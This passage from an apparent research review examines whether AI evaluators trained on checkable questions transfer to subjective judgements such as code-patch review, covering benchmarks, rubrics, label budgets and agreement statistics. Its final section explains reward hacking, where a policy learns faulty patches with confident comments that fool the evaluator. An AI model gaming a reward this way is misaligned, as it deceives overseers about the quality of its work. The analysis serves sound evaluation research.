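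Random label errors do not bias the share. If labels are wrong at a rate *n*, independently of the evaluators' mistakes, both differences in the formula shrink by a factor of 1 − 2*n*, and the factor cancels. Errors that the raters share are a bigger problem because the target-trained evaluator can learn to reproduce them, which raises *T* and makes transfer look smaller than it is.

### Harder questions

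Nobody can directly test an evaluator on questions that people cannot label. For their 2023 benchmark, *GENIES*, Clymer and colleagues therefore built 69 pairs of datasets as analogies. For each pair, they train a reward model on a source dataset and test it on a different target dataset. They also include an untrained baseline and an evaluator trained on at most 650 target examples.

Six of the pairs go from easy questions to hard ones, where difficulty depends on how many English speakers could judge the answers. A 30B model trained on easy Raven matrices, which are pattern-completion puzzles, scored 75% on much harder ones. (The paper gives 75% as the accuracy in one place and as a share of the accuracy of a model trained on the harder puzzles in another.) But ordinary fine-tuning transferred poorly from easy to hard programming questions and from easy to hard general instructions. Both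 are among 15 pairs that the researchers picked for variety and for poor transfer.

They also tested transfer to better work by training on comparisons between two poor responses and testing on comparisons between two better ones. This matters for an evaluator that has to keep judging a policy as it improves. The version of this test with general instructions is also among the 15 difficult pairs.

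An evaluator may also have to judge a model stronger than itself. Xie and colleagues connect this with weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker model supervises a more capable one (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). CTRL, their critic for code, learned from a 32B model's solutions and then advised GPT-4o. Averaged over three coding benchmarks, GPT-4o solved 43.5% of problems alone. After one round of criticism, it solved 44.1% with the untrained critic and 44.8% with CTRL. After five rounds, the figures were 43.7% and 45.8%. Training therefore helped the critic advise a stronger model, but only by about two points at most, and both the training and the test used coding problems.

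### New subjects with definite answers

In *GENIES*, a reward model trained on Python problems was 84% accurate on US history questions. *GENIES* reports this as 87% of the accuracy of an evaluator trained on US history, which implies that evaluator was about 97% accurate. Neither percentage accounts for the baseline, so the transfer may be weaker than it looks.

Their baseline picks whichever response the original language model assigns a higher probability as text. They account for this baseline with a measure called differential elicitation, which is (*P* − *B*)/*T* in the symbols above. Ordinary fine-tuning averaged 0.07 across the shifts to harder, unfamiliar or differently presented questions. Random guessing averaged −0.24, which implies the baseline was already right about 73% of the time. If the target-trained evaluators were nearly perfect, as they were on most datasets, training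 on the source questions recovered roughly 30% of the available gain over the baseline.

On the 15 difficult pairs, ordinary fine-tuning averaged 4%, while a perfect match with the target-trained evaluators would have averaged 48%, so fine-tuning recovered about 8% of the gain. The best method in the comparison, which looks for a direction in the model's internal activity that separates good responses from bad ones, reached 12%, or a quarter of the gain. Because the researchers chose these pairs for their difficulty, the 8% figure is not an estimate of how much fine-tuning would recover in an ordinary case.

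Accuracy on familiar questions was a poor guide to which method would transfer best. When the researchers trained and tested on the same kind of question, ordinary fine-tuning averaged 94% and the internal-activity method averaged 86%, but the internal-activity method transferred better. A developer who chooses a training method by its accuracy on proxy questions may therefore choose the wrong one.

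More recently, Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 on pairs of answers to mathematics problems and to real chatbot requests. The PPE Correctness benchmark tests it on five subjects with definite answers. The table shows the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter version.

| Subject | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 73.1% | 86.0% | 12.9 |
| University-level knowledge | 72.1% | 79.0% | 6.9 |
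| Short Python programs | 59.6% | 66.0% | 6.4 |
| Instructions a program can check | 62.3% | 67.3% | 5.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 61.2% | 65.9% | 4.7 |

The largest gain was in mathematics, the only subject with an answer key in the training data. The gains elsewhere were about half as large, but still too large to be due to chance. For the 8B model, the gains in graduate-level science (1.8 points) and checkable instructions (1.2 points) were small enough to be due to chance. The chatbot requests probably included some science and programming, so these subjects may not have been entirely new to J1.

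CTRL is a cleaner test because it was trained only on programming problems. On JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of GPT-4o answers to questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, it picked the better answer 64.3% of the time. Xie and colleagues describe this as competitive with stronger models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and conclude that the critic's judgement extends beyond code. With 350 pairs, the random error is about 5 percentage points either way. More importantly, transfer should be measured by how much CTRL outperforms the 32B coding model it started from on the questions that are not about code, rather than by how it compares with other models.

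### Criticism of general answers

OpenAI's CriticGPT learned mainly from Python code with planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues also ran it on a large set of answers from ChatGPT's training data that a human rater had marked as flawless. Most of these answers were not about code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer along with the criticism. In 24% of these cases, the contractor judged the problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate exercise, a second rater who saw no criticism gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers.

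The two percentages cannot be compared directly, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic flagged, while the 6% covers all answers in the exercise. If the critic flagged a quarter of the answers, it led contractors to serious problems in 6% of the total (0.25 × 24%), which is no better than a second rater working alone. If it flagged three quarters, the figure is 18%. Contractors who had just read a criticism may also have accepted some problems that were not real.

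Even a fair comparison with a second rater would measure how useful the critic is, not whether its skill transfers. Measuring transfer requires comparing it with a critic that lacks the special training, such as an ordinary version of ChatGPT, on the same answers. CriticGPT's training also went beyond code, because its reward model learned from critique comparisons and as much general ChatGPT data as the computing budget allowed, including human ratings of ordinary answers. The result does show that a critic built mainly for code can find real problems elsewhere, including hundreds that a human rater had missed.

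### Human preferences

J1's results allow a before-and-after comparison on human preferences. PPE Preference contains 10,200 pairs of answers, with votes from users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Test | 8B, before → after | 70B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 54.7 → 59.2 | 65.7 → 72.9 |
| PPE Preference | 56.4 → 60.3 | 65.9 → 66.3 |
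| RewardBench: Chat | 92.7 → 92.9 | 96.9 → 96.1 |
| RewardBench: Chat-Hard | 46.1 → 80.3 | 77.4 → 90.1 |
| RewardBench: Safety | 64.4 → 85.6 | 77.6 → 91.9 |
| RewardBench: Reasoning | 74.7 → 83.9 | 89.6 → 94.9 |

At 70B, training raised accuracy on checkable answers by 7.2 points but agreement with human votes by only 0.4. The standard error for one evaluator that agrees with the human vote on 66% of 10,200 pairs is √(0.66 × 0.34 / 10,200), or 0.47 points. Both versions judged the same pairs, so the error on the change depends on how often they differ. If exactly one of them agrees with the human vote on 20% of the pairs, the standard error of the change is √(0.20 / 10,200), or 0.44 points, and the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 1.3. Results also vary between training runs, and two 8B runs whose rewards should have been equivalent differed by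 0.3 points on this test.

J1's gain of 3.9 points at 8B is far too large to be sampling error, but it may have little to do with evaluator training. Whitehouse and colleagues also tested versions of the same Llama models that DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 written solutions from its R1 reasoning model, with no special training in judging. The 8B version gained 3.0 points on PPE Preference and 3.7 on PPE Correctness, so most of J1's gain at that size could come from learning to reason at greater length. The 70B version gained 0.2 points on PPE Preference and 5.4 on PPE Correctness, a pattern much like J1's.

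The 70B version of EvalPlanner, trained on J1's pairs with a different method, also improved on questions with checkable answers (from 65.7% to 70.2%) but not in agreement with human votes (from 65.9% to 65.6%). Three kinds of training made a 70B model better at recognising correct answers but left its agreement with voters almost unchanged.

J1 may have had little room to improve its agreement with voters on PPE Preference. The highest score in the comparison was 68.3%, from a 27B classifier trained on 237,000 preference pairs. Voters disagree with each other, and presumably also reward tone and layout. If 68.3% is used as a stand-in for *T*, the 70B version of J1 recovered 0.4 of a possible 2.4 points, or 17% of the gain, but sampling error alone makes this figure nearly useless. The 8B version recovered 3.9 of 11.9 points, or 33%. Armo, an 8B classifier trained on about a million preference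 pairs, scored only 60.6%, and if that is used as *T*, the same 3.9 points are 93% of the gain. Neither classifier is J1's starting model trained on the target task, and the 8B estimate changes almost threefold depending on which one is used.

J1's gain on Chat-Hard is more encouraging, but it may not reflect better subjective judgement. Whitehouse and colleagues used RewardBench to choose which version of the model to keep, so it is not an independent test. Most of J1's training pairs also used altered instructions. Wang and colleagues' evaluator had improved on these questions when trained on such pairs but not when trained on mathematics pairs, so J1's gain probably comes from the altered instructions too.

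The mixed training data are also the main obstacle to treating J1 as a test of transfer from checkable questions. More than three quarters of the training pairs came from requests that real people had made to a chatbot, as did the requests in PPE Preference. If agreement with voters had risen sharply, nobody could tell whether practice with mathematics or with chatbot requests had caused it.

### Following new grading instructions

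A subjective question usually comes with instructions. A maintainer might ask for one of five verdicts, a judgement of design as well as correctness, and a comment on anything missing. An evaluator trained on one format may become worse at following others.

*CompassJudger-1* (Cao, Lam and colleagues, 2024) tests for this problem with a two-part benchmark called JudgerBench. In Part A, the evaluator only has to choose between two answers, for about 1,500 pairs that people have voted on. Part B uses the grading instructions of four existing benchmarks for subjective questions, with their own scales and formats. Its reference verdicts come from GPT-4o, so it measures agreement with another model instead of with people.

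Some specialised evaluators could not complete Part B because they no longer followed the instructions, including Skywork's 8B model, which had scored 89.0% on RewardBench. Wang and colleagues' 70B evaluator could complete it. This evaluator scored higher on RewardBench than an ordinary 72B chat model from another family (90.0% against 83.2%), but it agreed with GPT-4o less often on Part B (59.8% against 68.1%).

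The same evaluator agreed with only 44.3% of the English votes in Part A. Random guessing would give 50%, so many of its errors were probably unreadable or missing verdicts. In Wang and colleagues' own tests, its agreement with people had risen slightly after training. The evaluator may therefore have kept its ability to judge but needed a familiar prompt to give a readable verdict.

An experiment by Cao and colleagues with a 7B model gives better evidence of the cause because it varied only the training data. They changed the proportion of examples that had a verdict without reasoning.

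| Share of verdict-only examples | RewardBench | JudgerBench |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 81.0 | 63.3 |
| 50% | 82.3 | 66.5 |
| 66% | 83.1 | 69.7 |
| 75% | 83.3 | 61.2 |
| 83% | 83.4 | 43.8 |

Adding verdict-only examples improved both scores until they made up about two thirds of the training mix. Beyond that, RewardBench rose by another 0.3 points while JudgerBench fell by 26. A developer who tracked only RewardBench would have kept adding these examples. Labels from a checker are also verdicts without reasoning, so an evaluator trained on them could develop the same problem, although one that writes out its reasoning during training may be less at risk. The final mix also included general instruction data, which slightly improved the model's judging and helped more with preserving its other abilities.

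### Matters of taste

*GENIES* tests whether a reward model can predict which of two comments in an online debating forum received more votes, which is close to a matter of taste. One of the 15 difficult pairs trains the model on judging mathematics and tests it on this task. The labels are a weak standard, since a student who checked a sample agreed with only 61% of them, compared with an average of about 94% for the datasets the student checked. A low score could therefore mean that the skill transferred poorly or that the votes are hard for anyone to predict.

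Cao and colleagues report, by topic, how often their 7B evaluator agreed with human votes. It learned from a broad mix of preference data, with extra pairs about mathematics and code. On the English votes, it agreed with people more often than the ordinary chat model of the same size about reasoning (58% against 43%) and code (75% against 65%), but less often about creative writing (58% against 61%) and the humanities (43% against 52%). One would expect this pattern if skill at checkable subjects did not carry over to taste. On the Chinese votes, however, the evaluator agreed with people more often than the chat model did about creative writing (59% against 52%). With about 75 pairs per topic, the standard error of each figure is around 6 points, so most of these differences could be chance.

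Stories are a clearer case, with evidence that training on the target question helps. *LitBench* (2025), a benchmark for judging creative writing, includes a training set of 43,000 story pairs from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to prompts. It reports that small reward models (1 to 7 billion parameters) trained on these pairs did better than the best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. So *T* in the formula can be well above what prompting alone achieves, which leaves a gain for proxy training to recover.

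The same experiments give a reason to doubt that it would recover much. Training the evaluators to write out their reasoning made them worse at judging stories, even when the reasoning came from a much stronger model. Most methods that improve judgement on checkable questions rely on this kind of reasoning. An evaluator that learns from mathematics to list criteria and search for errors may overlook what makes readers prefer one competent story to another. *LitBench* did not test an evaluator trained on mathematics, so this is a guess.

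### Comparing the studies

The table shows the main results. "Baseline" means whatever each study compared its trained evaluator with, which is often not the untrained model.

| Study | Training questions | Test questions | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | Python answers | US history answers | Target-trained evaluator, about 97% | 84% |
| Clymer and colleagues | Various | 15 difficult targets | The more probable response | About 8% of the gain recovered |
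| Wang and colleagues | School mathematics pairs | Hard chat questions | Untrained model, 59% | 59% |
| Xie and colleagues | Programming problems | Knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code | Other models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3%, described as competitive |
| McAleese and colleagues | Mostly code with planted bugs, plus general ratings | "Flawless" answers, mostly not code | Second rater, serious problems in 6% of all answers | Serious problems in 24% of flagged answers |
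| Whitehouse and colleagues, 70B | Mathematics and altered instructions | Checkable answers | Untrained model, 65.7% | 72.9% |
| Whitehouse and colleagues, 70B | Mathematics and altered instructions | Human votes | Untrained model, 65.9% | 66.3% |
| Cao and colleagues, 7B | Broad preference data | English human votes | Chat model of the same size, 56.7% | 57.0% |
| *LitBench* | Story pairs | Other story pairs | Best prompted judge | Small trained models did better |

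Wang and colleagues' run on mathematics pairs comes closest to the experiment described above, because it trained the model only on checkable questions and tested it before and after training. But the hard chat questions on RewardBench still have intended answers, and the run did not include an evaluator trained on the target questions for comparison.

Results from several newer evaluators don't isolate transfer either. RM-R1 and CompassJudger-2, both from 2025, were rewarded only for correct verdicts, like J1. According to *S2J* (2025), both learned from extensive preference data, so a high score on human preferences could come from that training rather than from transfer. *S2J* also trains its evaluator on human preferences, mixed with mathematics and factual questions.

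*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) does separate the training questions from the source of the reward, although it trains policies instead of evaluators. Its small models improved at mathematics and code almost as much from chat prompts scored by a reward model as from mathematics problems scored by a checker. Improvement on open-ended tasks, however, required a reward model and grew as the prompts became more open-ended, while gains from a checker levelled off whatever the prompts. If evaluators behave the same way, checkable questions alone will only partly teach them to judge subjective questions well. But writing an essay and judging one are different skills, so this needs to be tested on evaluators directly.

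Such a test would be fairly cheap to run with J1's data. A developer could train three copies of an 8B model on 5,000 pairs each. One would train on mathematics pairs, one on altered-instruction pairs, and one on pairs with Chatbot Arena votes. The developer would then compare all three with the untrained model on PPE Preference. The score of the copy trained on votes would be *T*, and the other two scores would show what share of the gain each copy recovered. If *T* were only about four points above *B*, as Armo's score suggests, sampling error on 10,200 pairs would leave each share uncertain by roughly 25 percentage points either way. The test could then distinguish almost no transfer from almost complete transfer, but not 30% from 50%.

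## Applying the evaluator to subjective questions with few human labels

Training on questions with known answers may teach an evaluator only some of the skills it needs for subjective questions. A developer who wants to know whether a maintainer would merge a patch can partly compensate by asking narrower questions and using a small number of human labels where they help most. Some of those labels are needed to decide whether the evaluator is good enough to use.

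### Breaking the question into narrower ones

"Would a maintainer merge this patch?" combines several questions, including whether the patch duplicates code already in the project, whether it changes anything unrelated to the issue, and whether its names are clear. A written list of such criteria is called a rubric. *The Rules of the Game*, a May 2026 survey by Liu, Jin and colleagues, traces the idea to educational assessment. The evaluator marks each item in the rubric, and a fixed rule combines the marks into a score.

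The narrower questions are closer to the evaluator's training tasks. Looking for a duplicated function, for example, is much like looking for a planted bug. A program can answer some of the questions, such as whether the patch changes unrelated files. The rest still need judgement, and someone has to decide how much each question counts.

Saad-Falcon, Vivek and colleagues (2024) call such items "natural language unit tests" in *LMUNIT*, after the unit tests used to check software. Their evaluator, LMUnit, reads a test, a prompt and a response, and scores the response from 0 to 6. Like Kwok and colleagues' method, it averages the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. For some of the training data, a model wrote a test and then several responses that satisfied it to different degrees. On 190 questions about finance and engineering, the 70B version agreed with experts on 93.6% of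 the items, compared with 81.8% for GPT-4o. People had already vetted those items, which probably removed the vaguest ones.

The researchers also tested whether explicit items help people agree. Fifteen experienced annotators chose between responses to 20 queries. Some had no guidance, some used a general five-point specification, and some first answered tests that people had written for each query. Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.04 without guidance, about 0.32 with the general specification (inferred from the reported improvements), and 0.52 with the tests.

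The annotators who answered the tests picked the response that passed more of them 89% of the time, so the tests largely determined their verdicts. The study is small, and it shows that the annotators applied the same standard, which could be a poor one, since a rubric based on something irrelevant, such as the number of semicolons, would also produce high agreement.

Splitting the question into several tests did not by itself make LMUnit more accurate. On half of RewardBench, the 70B version scored 91.6% when asked only whether the response was helpful, 91.0% with eight equally weighted general tests, and 81.8% with eight tests that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written for each prompt. The general tests helped only after the researchers used the other half of the benchmark to learn how much weight to give each one, which raised the score to 93.4%.

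### A rubric item marked by a model is not a known label

When a model marks a rubric item, the mark is only that model's opinion, even though the item often has a yes-or-no answer, like the questions a checker settles. These opinions can be unreliable. *RubricEval* (2026), a benchmark for marking single items, reports that GPT-4o was right on 55.97% of the benchmark's hard subset, where guessing would give about 50% if met and unmet items were equally common. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested judges on the long outputs of AI agents and found significant noise even with advanced models.

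Good results with rubrics can also depend on the judge having an official answer, and subjective questions, such as whether a patch is well designed, don't have one. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) measures how closely different AI judges' scores agree, using a coefficient whose maximum is 1. Agreement was 0.880 with a full rubric and 0.888 with only the official answer, but fell to 0.628 without the official answer. The rubric's criteria made almost no difference to agreement once the judges had the official answer.

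An evaluator may mark every criterion correctly and still reach the wrong verdict. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), another survey, describes a study in which criteria about users' trust predicted how many people became customers, while criteria about technical capability did not. A developer therefore has to check the individual marks and also compare the combined score with people's verdicts.

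### Deciding which rubrics to trust

A bad rubric can make an evaluator less accurate than it would be with no rubric. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) tested an evaluator built from Qwen3-8B on 300 difficult pairs of answers, with and without rubrics that the starting model had written. The evaluator chose the better answer 61.0% of the time with no rubric, 74.7% with rubrics that GPT-5 had rated as good, and 49.3% with rubrics it had rated as bad. GPT-5's ratings depended partly on how well a rubric separated the preferred answer from the rejected one, so some of this difference comes from how the rubrics were rated.

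They then trained the evaluator to recognise misleading rubrics, using only pairs of answers with a label for the better one:

1. A model writes 16 rubrics for each pair.
2. For each rubric, a program computes *m* = log P(better answer) − log P(worse answer), using the probabilities that the model assigns after reading the rubric.
3. The rubric with the highest *m* gets the label "helpful" if it leads the model to the right answer with a higher *m* than having no rubric. The one with the lowest *m* gets the label "misleading" if it leads to the wrong answer with a lower *m* than having no rubric. The program drops pairs that don't yield both.
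4. The evaluator reads a rubric, calls it helpful or misleading, and picks an answer. GRPO rewards it for getting each of these right.

The researchers also train a second model to write helpful rubrics. After training, if the evaluator calls a rubric misleading, it judges the pair again without the rubric. When the share of bad rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, its accuracy fell from 76% to 70%, while the accuracy of an evaluator without this training fell from 73% to 52%. But with a weaker starting model, the trained evaluator did slightly worse than the other one when most rubrics were good, probably because it rejected useful ones.

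A program computes the labels "helpful" and "misleading", so they are known. But they record how a rubric affected one model's answer, and a rubric can push a model towards the right answer for a bad reason.

C2 also accepts or rejects a whole rubric, so it can lose nine good items because of one bad one. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) works with individual items. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it estimates a student's ability from answers to questions that vary in how informative they are. Here it estimates the quality of a response from the marks on its items. In an experiment that corrupted some of the marks on 30% of the items, this method beat ordinary item scoring by 3 to 7 points on a measure of similarity at a corruption level of 0.20. The method has a weakness for maintainers' decisions, because an item about security may have little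 to do with the other items and still be a good reason to reject a patch.

### Many poor labels or a few good ones

A developer with a fixed budget can buy a few careful judgements or many hurried ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this choice on language tasks with two possible answers. They priced a correct label at a fictitious $1 and a poor one, produced by a very small model, at $0.10, though only the ratio matters. They trained an 8B model on the poor labels, then on the correct ones.

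| Budget | Best use of the money | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | Only poor labels | 70% |
| $257 | About 90% poor labels | 77% |
| $1,025 | About 30% poor labels | 82% |
| $4,097 | Only good labels | 87% |

At $257, the best mix is roughly 1,200 poor labels and 135 good ones. The model first learns the task from the poor labels, and then a few good labels correct it more cheaply than more poor ones would. Larger models need fewer examples to learn the task. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% on a test of general knowledge after training on the minimum of ten good examples, so Mallen and Belrose found no budget at which poor labels were worth buying for it.

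An evaluator already trained on test results resembles a model trained on poor labels, because a test result is a cheap but often wrong label for the maintainer's decision. By analogy, any further money for labels should go towards careful judgements from maintainers. The analogy is loose because every task in the experiment had a definite answer, and because the poor labels came from a small model, whose mistakes may be easier to unlearn than the habits that hurried raters share.

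### Using human labels to set priorities

A few hundred labels are too few to teach an evaluator what good code is, but they may be enough to teach it how much each quality matters. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, had 21 AI judges compare pairs of answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail. They kept those comparisons fixed and used people's or benchmarks' verdicts to fit one weight per attribute:

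P(A is preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*b* + *w*₁*d*₁ + … + *w*₈₇*d*₈₇))),

where each *d* records which answer has more of an attribute, each *w* is that attribute's weight, and *b* is a constant.

Suppose patch A duplicates less code and changes fewer lines, while patch B has better tests. Each advantage for A counts as +1 and each advantage for B as −1. If a maintainer gives these attributes weights of 1.5, 0.2 and 1.0, the weighted sum is 0.7, which corresponds to a 67% chance of preferring A. If another maintainer sees the same differences but cares more about tests, with weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 1.5, the sum is −0.8 and the chance is 31%.

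Fitting the weights raised average agreement with the reference verdicts from 66.5% to 72.0% on new pairs, and all 21 judges improved. The gain was about 4 points without one dataset whose labels were unusually easy to predict from style. The researchers also compared this method with fine-tuning on four of the judges:

| Training labels from each dataset | Change from fitting weights | Change from fine-tuning |
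|---|---|---|
| 32 | −0.8 to +2.2 points | – |
| 256 | +1.7 to +4.1 points | −2.1 to +1.9 points |
| All available | +3.5 to +5.7 points | +1.6 to +9.2 points |

With plenty of labels, fine-tuning did better than fitting weights on three of the four judges, presumably because it can also change how a judge processes the answers. In a separate test on three datasets, the gains from fitting weights leveled off after 128 to 256 labels. The method saves human time but requires more computing, since comparing one pair of answers on 87 attributes in both orders takes 174 calls to the model.

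### Learning from experts' written feedback

An expert who has spent an hour judging a piece of work can usually explain their score, and the explanation may teach an evaluator more than the score does. Ye and Benton tested this on their short stories and research plans, with Claude Opus models as the expert. The expert model criticises and scores samples of the policy's work, and the evaluator learns from this feedback. The policy then trains on the evaluator's scores for a few hundred steps. Then the expert model reviews new samples, and the cycle repeats.

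The table shows the share of the gain recovered, where 100% means the policy did as well as one trained directly on the expert's scores.

| Policy and task | How the evaluator used the feedback | Share recovered | Expert samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, research plans | A rubric in its prompt | Up to 35% | 30 times fewer |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, research plans | Fine-tuning | 100% | 10 times fewer |
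| Qwen3-8B, stories | A rubric in its prompt | Up to 35% | 50 times fewer |
| Qwen3-8B, stories | Fine-tuning | About 80% | Up to 20 times fewer |
| Qwen3-8B, stories | Fine-tuning | 100% | 3 times fewer |

The thirtyfold saving is less useful than it sounds. For Haiku, an evaluator with an ordinary grading prompt recovered 39% of the gain without learning from any feedback, although the researchers used some expert samples to decide when to stop training. The rubrics therefore added nothing for Haiku, but they helped for Qwen, where the ordinary prompt recovered only 8%.

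The tenfold reduction in samples from fine-tuning is more convincing, but it still leaves on the order of 10,000 samples. Reviewing them at an hour each would take one person about five working years. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice. A human expert's feedback may also be less consistent than a model's.

Experiments with stories suggest that the expert's written comments matter more than the scores. An evaluator trained only on the scores soon became unreliable as a reward. One that learned only from the comments did as well as one that learned from both.

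Both studies suggest that a developer gains little by choosing carefully which samples to label. Ye and Benton did no better by choosing samples on which the evaluator was inconsistent or disagreed with the expert than by choosing at random. In Mallen and Belrose's study, choosing uncertain cases raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at the $257 budget but didn't improve it at larger budgets. A random sample also lets the developer estimate accuracy.

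With 600 judgements from maintainers, a developer could reasonably use 200 to fit weights and keep 400 to test the evaluator. Those 400 are enough for two maintainers to judge the same 200 patches.

### Tests that need no experts

Before using any of those 400 judgements, the developer can test the evaluator on cases where the correct result is obvious. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI grading of legal answers, proposes two sets of tests. In the first, an empty answer, an off-topic answer and a copy of the facts should all score near zero, while a reference solution should score high. In the second, the developer changes a real answer and checks whether the score responds as specified in advance. Padding must not raise the score, a faithful paraphrase must not change it, and removing a decisive reason must lower it.

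These are known labels for a subjective task, and they are easy to adapt to patches. A patch for a different issue should fail, adding comments should not raise the score, and deleting the line that fixes the bug should lower it. *SoK* also requires the judge to quote the passage that earns each mark, so a program can check that the passage exists.

*PReMISE* (2026) adds a harder test: one model reads the rubric and tries to write answers that score well but violate the rubric's purpose. An evaluator that fails any of these tests needs fixing before anyone pays for expert labels. Passing them is weak evidence that the evaluator can tell a good patch from an adequate one.

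### Deciding whether to accept the evaluator

The final decision depends on comparing the evaluator with experts. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, built AI judges for answers about the news, using written standards drawn from interviews with experts. They apply two tests:

1. Two experts who did not write the standards label the same answers independently. If they agree too little, the developers revise the standards.
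2. A senior expert settles the disagreements, and the developers compare the AI judge with the settled labels on answers that they did not use to build it.

If the experts can't apply the standards consistently, nobody knows what the judge is supposed to reproduce.

Both tests need a measure that allows for lucky agreement. The simplest is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two raters agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected if each gave the same number of yeses and noes at random. In this invented example, an evaluator and a maintainer judge two sets of 200 patches.

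| | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 90 | 162 |
| Only the evaluator accepts | 30 | 18 |
| Only the maintainer accepts | 10 | 18 |
| Both reject | 70 | 2 |
| Agreement, *p*ₒ | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Expected by chance, *p*ₑ | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| κ | 0.60 | 0 |

In set 1, the evaluator accepts 60% of the patches and the maintainer 50%, so chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.50. In set 2, both accept 90%, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Agreement is higher in set 2, but the results there provide no evidence that the evaluator can predict which patches the maintainer will reject.

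*Autorubric* (2026) reports that about 93% of answers met one rubric item, so a judge could be right about that often by passing every answer. Kappa for that item was close to 0. On a question that asked for the errors in a flawed response, kappa was 0.83. For an item that gave partial credit, it was −0.39, because the judge tended to award credit that the human grader had withheld.

Goldfarb and colleagues measure agreement between experts with Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance and can handle more than two raters. They require an alpha of at least 0.67 between experts and an F1 above 0.70 for the judge.

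| What the raters decide | Agreement between experts (alpha) | AI judge against settled labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether the state controls the outlet | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Whether the answer is politically neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Which way a non-neutral answer leans | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The last standard fails the first test, so the judge's F1 of 0.79 on it should not be enough for acceptance. The standard for state control passes narrowly, but with about 150 test cases, its alpha could plausibly be between 0.52 and 0.83.

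The F1 threshold is also easy to pass when most cases have the same answer. These F1 scores are averages weighted by how often each answer occurs, so an evaluator that always gives the same answer scores above 0.70 if that answer is correct in about 80% of cases or more. Its unweighted average would be low, but these judges' unweighted averages run from 0.73 to 0.95, so they learned more than to repeat the most common answer. A developer should also set a threshold for kappa and include extra examples of rare verdicts in the test.

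Accurate marks on single items still did not guarantee accurate overall scores. The judge agreed well with experts about which sources were bad (κ = 0.79), far better than judges that Codex and Claude Code designed without the experts' standards (0.30 and 0.03). But when the researchers combined the marks into a score for each response, those scores correlated with the experts' scores at only 0.37. A developer who plans to use a combined score should run the second test on that score.

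### When raters disagree for good reasons

Both acceptance tests treat disagreement as a problem to remove, and there is a good case for this. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. Much disagreement also comes from carelessness or an unclear question. The maintainers in METR's study rejected many patches that their projects had already merged, and LMUnit's annotators agreed much more when given explicit tests. A project also has to decide whether to merge a patch, even if its maintainers disagree.

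The opposing view is that a divided vote can correctly describe a case. If three of five competent maintainers would accept a patch, the label "acceptable" leaves out the two who would not. Goldfarb and colleagues call such differences "reasonable pluralism". They refer these cases to a larger group and, if that fails, take a majority vote. They acknowledge that a single label does not show ambiguity that may matter, and they plan to record that ambiguity in future.

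*JudgeProfile* offers some evidence that people can disagree about which answer is better while largely agreeing about the answers' attributes. Cao and colleagues gave seven people 21 pairs of answers on which AI judges had disagreed. Two people chose the same winner 57.6% of the time, but agreed 92.8% of the time about which answer had more of a given attribute. AI judges that preferred different answers still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons.

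The averages overstate how uniform perception is. The human study covers only 55 attribute comparisons on selected cases. The figure for AI judges leaves out comparisons where a judge reversed its preference when the order of the answers was swapped, and these are probably the hardest. When AI judges preferred different answers, they agreed only 64.2% of the time about which was more factually accurate. If judges disagree about a fact, usually one of them is wrong, and treating the disagreement as a difference in priorities would leave the error uncorrected.

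The developer can separate the two kinds of disagreement by asking raters about the items as well as the verdict. If two maintainers disagree about whether a patch duplicates existing code, someone can settle it by searching the project. If they agree about the duplication but disagree about whether it matters, asking more raters will show how opinion is divided but won't resolve the disagreement. Showing each maintainer a few of the same patches again weeks later also helps, because a real difference in priorities should persist, while a careless mistake often won't.

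When maintainers still disagree about a patch, the developer can train the evaluator to predict the share who would accept it. If the evaluator gives only a yes-or-no verdict on patches that divide maintainers three to two, even always siding with the majority would match a randomly chosen maintainer only 60% of the time. If one project's maintainers make the decision, the developer can fit separate weights for that project to reflect their priorities.

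## Using the evaluator as a reward while another model trains

Testing an evaluator on a fixed set of answers shows how well it judges those answers. When the evaluator supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, its verdicts also affect which answers it judges next, because the model being trained produces more of whatever scores highly, including any bad answers that the evaluator wrongly approves.

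Suppose a software issue is too hard for the policy, so every patch it writes is faulty. The evaluator rejects 99 of every 100 patches and approves one because of its long, confident comments, so the evaluator is 99% accurate on this issue. But only the approved patch earns a reward, so training makes patches like it more common. If they become 90% of the policy's attempts, the evaluator's accuracy falls to 10%, although the evaluator has not changed. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy earns reward without doing what the developer wanted.

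The policy's answers also change during training, so an evaluator trained on its early answers may not detect its newer mistakes. Retraining the evaluator on recent answers requires new labels, and answers to subjective prompts usually don't have them.

### How Kimi K2 updates its critic

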